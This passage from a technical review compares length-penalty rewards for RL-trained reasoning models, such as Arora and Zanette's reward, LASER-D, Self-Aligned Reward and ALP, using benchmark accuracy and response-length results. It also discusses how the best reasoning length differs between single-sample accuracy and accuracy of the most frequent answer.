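Raising the weight eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.4, changed the length of MATH500 responses by only about 10% and accuracy by only 0.2 points. In Arora and Zanette's experiments without the division, the same increase nearly halved the length of the 1.5B model's MATH500 responses and lowered its accuracy by 8.6 points. If Liu and colleagues kept GRPO's usual division, the small effect is what we would expect from the cancellation. It would also be stronger evidence than GR3's two runs because it covers four weights.

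The 7B model is an exception to the pattern of losing accuracy only on easy problems. At a weight of 0.2, its accuracy fell by 3.2 points on MATH500 and by about 5 points on each of the three harder benchmarks. Its average response shrank from 8,213 tokens before training to 2,273 after, which may have been too short for hard problems as well.

Liu and colleagues cut off the 1.5B models' reasoning at limits from 500 to 8,000 tokens and made them answer. The models trained with Arora and Zanette's reward did well at small limits because their reasoning was shorter, so more of it fitted.

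LASER-D, the version in the table, sorts problems into easy, medium and hard by the share of correct responses and gives each class its own target. At regular intervals during training, it samples responses to a separate set of problems and picks the shortest target that satisfies

share of responses within the target × minimum number of correct responses in the class ≥ 1

With eight responses per problem, the minimum is six for easy problems, three for medium ones and one for hard ones. The target for easy problems therefore has to fit only a sixth of the responses, but the target for hard problems has to fit all of them, which is why it stayed near the 16,384-token limit throughout training.

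These targets also adjust to the current model, but they cannot fall below a minimum the developer chooses. Once correct responses are within the target, shortening them further doesn't increase the reward. That may be why LASER-D kept more accuracy on MATH500 than Arora and Zanette's reward did, although its responses there were about 40% longer.

### Self-Aligned Reward: two length scales without the division

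Han and colleagues compared Arora and Zanette's reward with a version of O1-Pruner's ratio, using Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards. They trained for 500 steps and sampled about 512,000 responses, 20 times as many as in Arora and Zanette's runs. They gave both length terms a weight of 0.05. Their version of Arora and Zanette's term runs from −1 to 1, so a weight of 0.05 on it is about as strong as a weight of 0.1 in the original formula.

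The comparison also includes their own method, Self-Aligned Reward, which doesn't count tokens. It uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

reward = 1 − (perplexity of the answer given the question / perplexity of the answer alone)

They limit this value to between −1 and 1, multiply it by 0.2 and add it to the correctness reward. An answer scores well if the question makes it much easier to predict. The first use of a number or name from the question raises the score, while repeating it adds little, so long answers usually score lower. The results, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, were:

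| Model | GRPO | Ratio to the mean | Arora and Zanette | Self-Aligned Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.4% (763 tokens) | 52.6% (572) | 52.1% (667) | 54.1% (602) |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1% (1,031) | 67.8% (609) | 67.4% (579) | 71.4% (894) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.9% (448) | 40.6% (393) | 40.8% (375) | 46.2% (368) |
| Gemma3-1B | 31.8% (1,866) | 31.2% (1,530) | 31.3% (1,237) | 32.2% (1,017) |

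The two length rewards differ in scale and correctness gate, but their average accuracies were within about half a point of each other on every model. Arora and Zanette's reward lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points on three models and by 5.1 points on Phi-3.5-mini. Qwen3-1.7B lost only 0.8 points on MATH, a benchmark similar to the one on which Li and colleagues reported losses of 11 and 27 points.

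This suggests that long training alone does not cause the large losses on easy problems, and that dividing by the standard deviation of rewards is the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because these models started with much shorter responses and had a limit of 4,096 tokens. A controlled test would train the same model twice with Arora and Zanette's reward for 800 steps, once with the division and once without.

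The results for each benchmark also give some support to Li and colleagues' explanation. On GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, Arora and Zanette's z-score shortened responses by 27% to 38% relative to GRPO, and the ratio shortened them by 14% to 28%. The z-score shortened responses more than the ratio did on every model. On 933 AIME problems, the z-score shortened Qwen3-1.7B's responses by 4%, and the ratio shortened them by 29%.

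So a z-score seems to put relatively more pressure on easy problems. Another possible explanation is that the ratio has no correctness gate, so it also penalises long wrong answers, which are most common on hard problems. The pattern was weaker elsewhere, and on Qwen3-4B both rewards shortened AIME responses by about half.

Han and colleagues scored different kinds of answer with both rewards. Arora and Zanette's reward gave an advantage of 1.25 to a correct answer with no reasoning and 0.81 to a concise, reasoned one, while Self-Aligned Reward gave them −0.04 and 1.15. This difference may explain part of Self-Aligned Reward's better accuracy, although Qwen3-4B's responses were also about 50% longer with it than with the length rewards.

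Accuracy could fall more outside the training problems. On LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning, Phi-3.5-mini scored 67.6% after GRPO, 51.0% with the ratio, 49.8% with Arora and Zanette's reward and 57.4% with Self-Aligned Reward. The other three models lost at most 3.6 points with either length reward.

### Comparing methods at the same length

Two models trained with different length rewards usually also differ in how much their answers were shortened, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reward. In Li and colleagues' main results on AIME 2024, their 7B model trained with GR3 scored 60.1% with 7,923 tokens, while the released DLER model scored 49.5% with 3,272. These results don't show which reward would do better at 5,000 tokens.

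Training settings that don't target length can also change response length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes training Qwen3-1.7B-Base without a length penalty. With 16 updates per batch of responses, response length and accuracy both declined. With one update per batch, length grew steadily and accuracy remained stable.

The main experiments therefore kept the training setup fixed and varied the strength of each length control, which produced a series of models with different average lengths. Each step sampled 16 responses to 64 prompts, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per response. Only one of the sweeps scored a response's length against others in its group:

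| Method | How it treats length | Models and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO-LP (Arora and Zanette's reward) | z-score among correct responses | 1.5B distillation, mathematics |
| Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) | fixed penalty per token, multiplied by the group's solve rate | all three models in mathematics, 1.5B distillation in programming |
| DRPO | weight based on length relative to a fixed maximum | 1.5B distillation, mathematics |

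The other two models were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. ALP uses the group of answers to measure a prompt's difficulty but doesn't compare their lengths, so the findings for those models and for programming are about length control in general, not relative length rewards.

With all three methods, including Arora and Zanette's reward, the 1.5B distillation's accuracy on all four mathematics benchmarks rose with average length to a peak, then levelled off or fell. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the best ALP model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens, while the model trained without a length penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

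The peak did not appear in every case. For Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly exceeded the best ALP model. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four benchmarks, accuracy rose with length across the whole range for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base, so the best length there may be longer than any tested.

The peak remained in two checks of other explanations, both on the 1.5B distillation. The first tested whether strong penalties lower accuracy because the model trains on fewer tokens. It gave every model the same 576 GPU-hours of training, so the models with shorter answers trained for more steps. The second doubled the 32,000-token testing limit to see whether very long responses fail because they hit it.

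Even with the second check, some of the decline at long lengths could come from responses that never reach an answer. Most responses that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000, so a higher limit did not help them finish.

Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), a related method, samples 16 responses to a prompt and trains on only the eight shortest. In the same setup, it led to longer responses than training without any length control. According to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, this is probably because discarding the longest responses also discards long wrong answers, so the model never learns to avoid them.

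### The most frequent answer and a single sample

The best length also depends on how people use the model. The same sweeps measured sample accuracy, the share of individual responses that are right, and mode accuracy, the share of problems for which the most frequent answer is right. They used 64 responses to each AIME and AMC problem and 16 to each MATH500 problem.

Mode accuracy generally kept improving with length even where sample accuracy levelled off or fell. Two invented models show how this can happen on a pair of problems:

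| Model | Correct responses, problem 1 | Correct responses, problem 2 | Sample accuracy | Mode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brief | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| long | 45% | 45% | 45% | 100% |

The long model is right less often in a single attempt, but if its wrong answers are scattered among many values, its most frequent answer is correct on both problems. The brief model answers consistently, but its usual answer to the second problem is wrong.

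*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* measured scatter as the average share of responses that differ from the most frequent answer. For the 1.5B distillation and Qwen3-1.7B on MATH500, this share was lowest near the length with the best sample accuracy and higher on either side. Models with short responses had high scatter because they did not converge on one answer. In models with long responses, the most frequent answer was more often correct, but a growing share of responses differed from it. On Qwen3-4B-Base, scatter increased with length.

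Some shortening can save tokens and make single responses more accurate, but the same shortening may lower accuracy when a user samples many responses and takes the most frequent answer. Shorter responses do let the user sample more of them with the same total number of tokens. Most tests of relative length rewards report only the average accuracy of single responses, so they would not show this loss.
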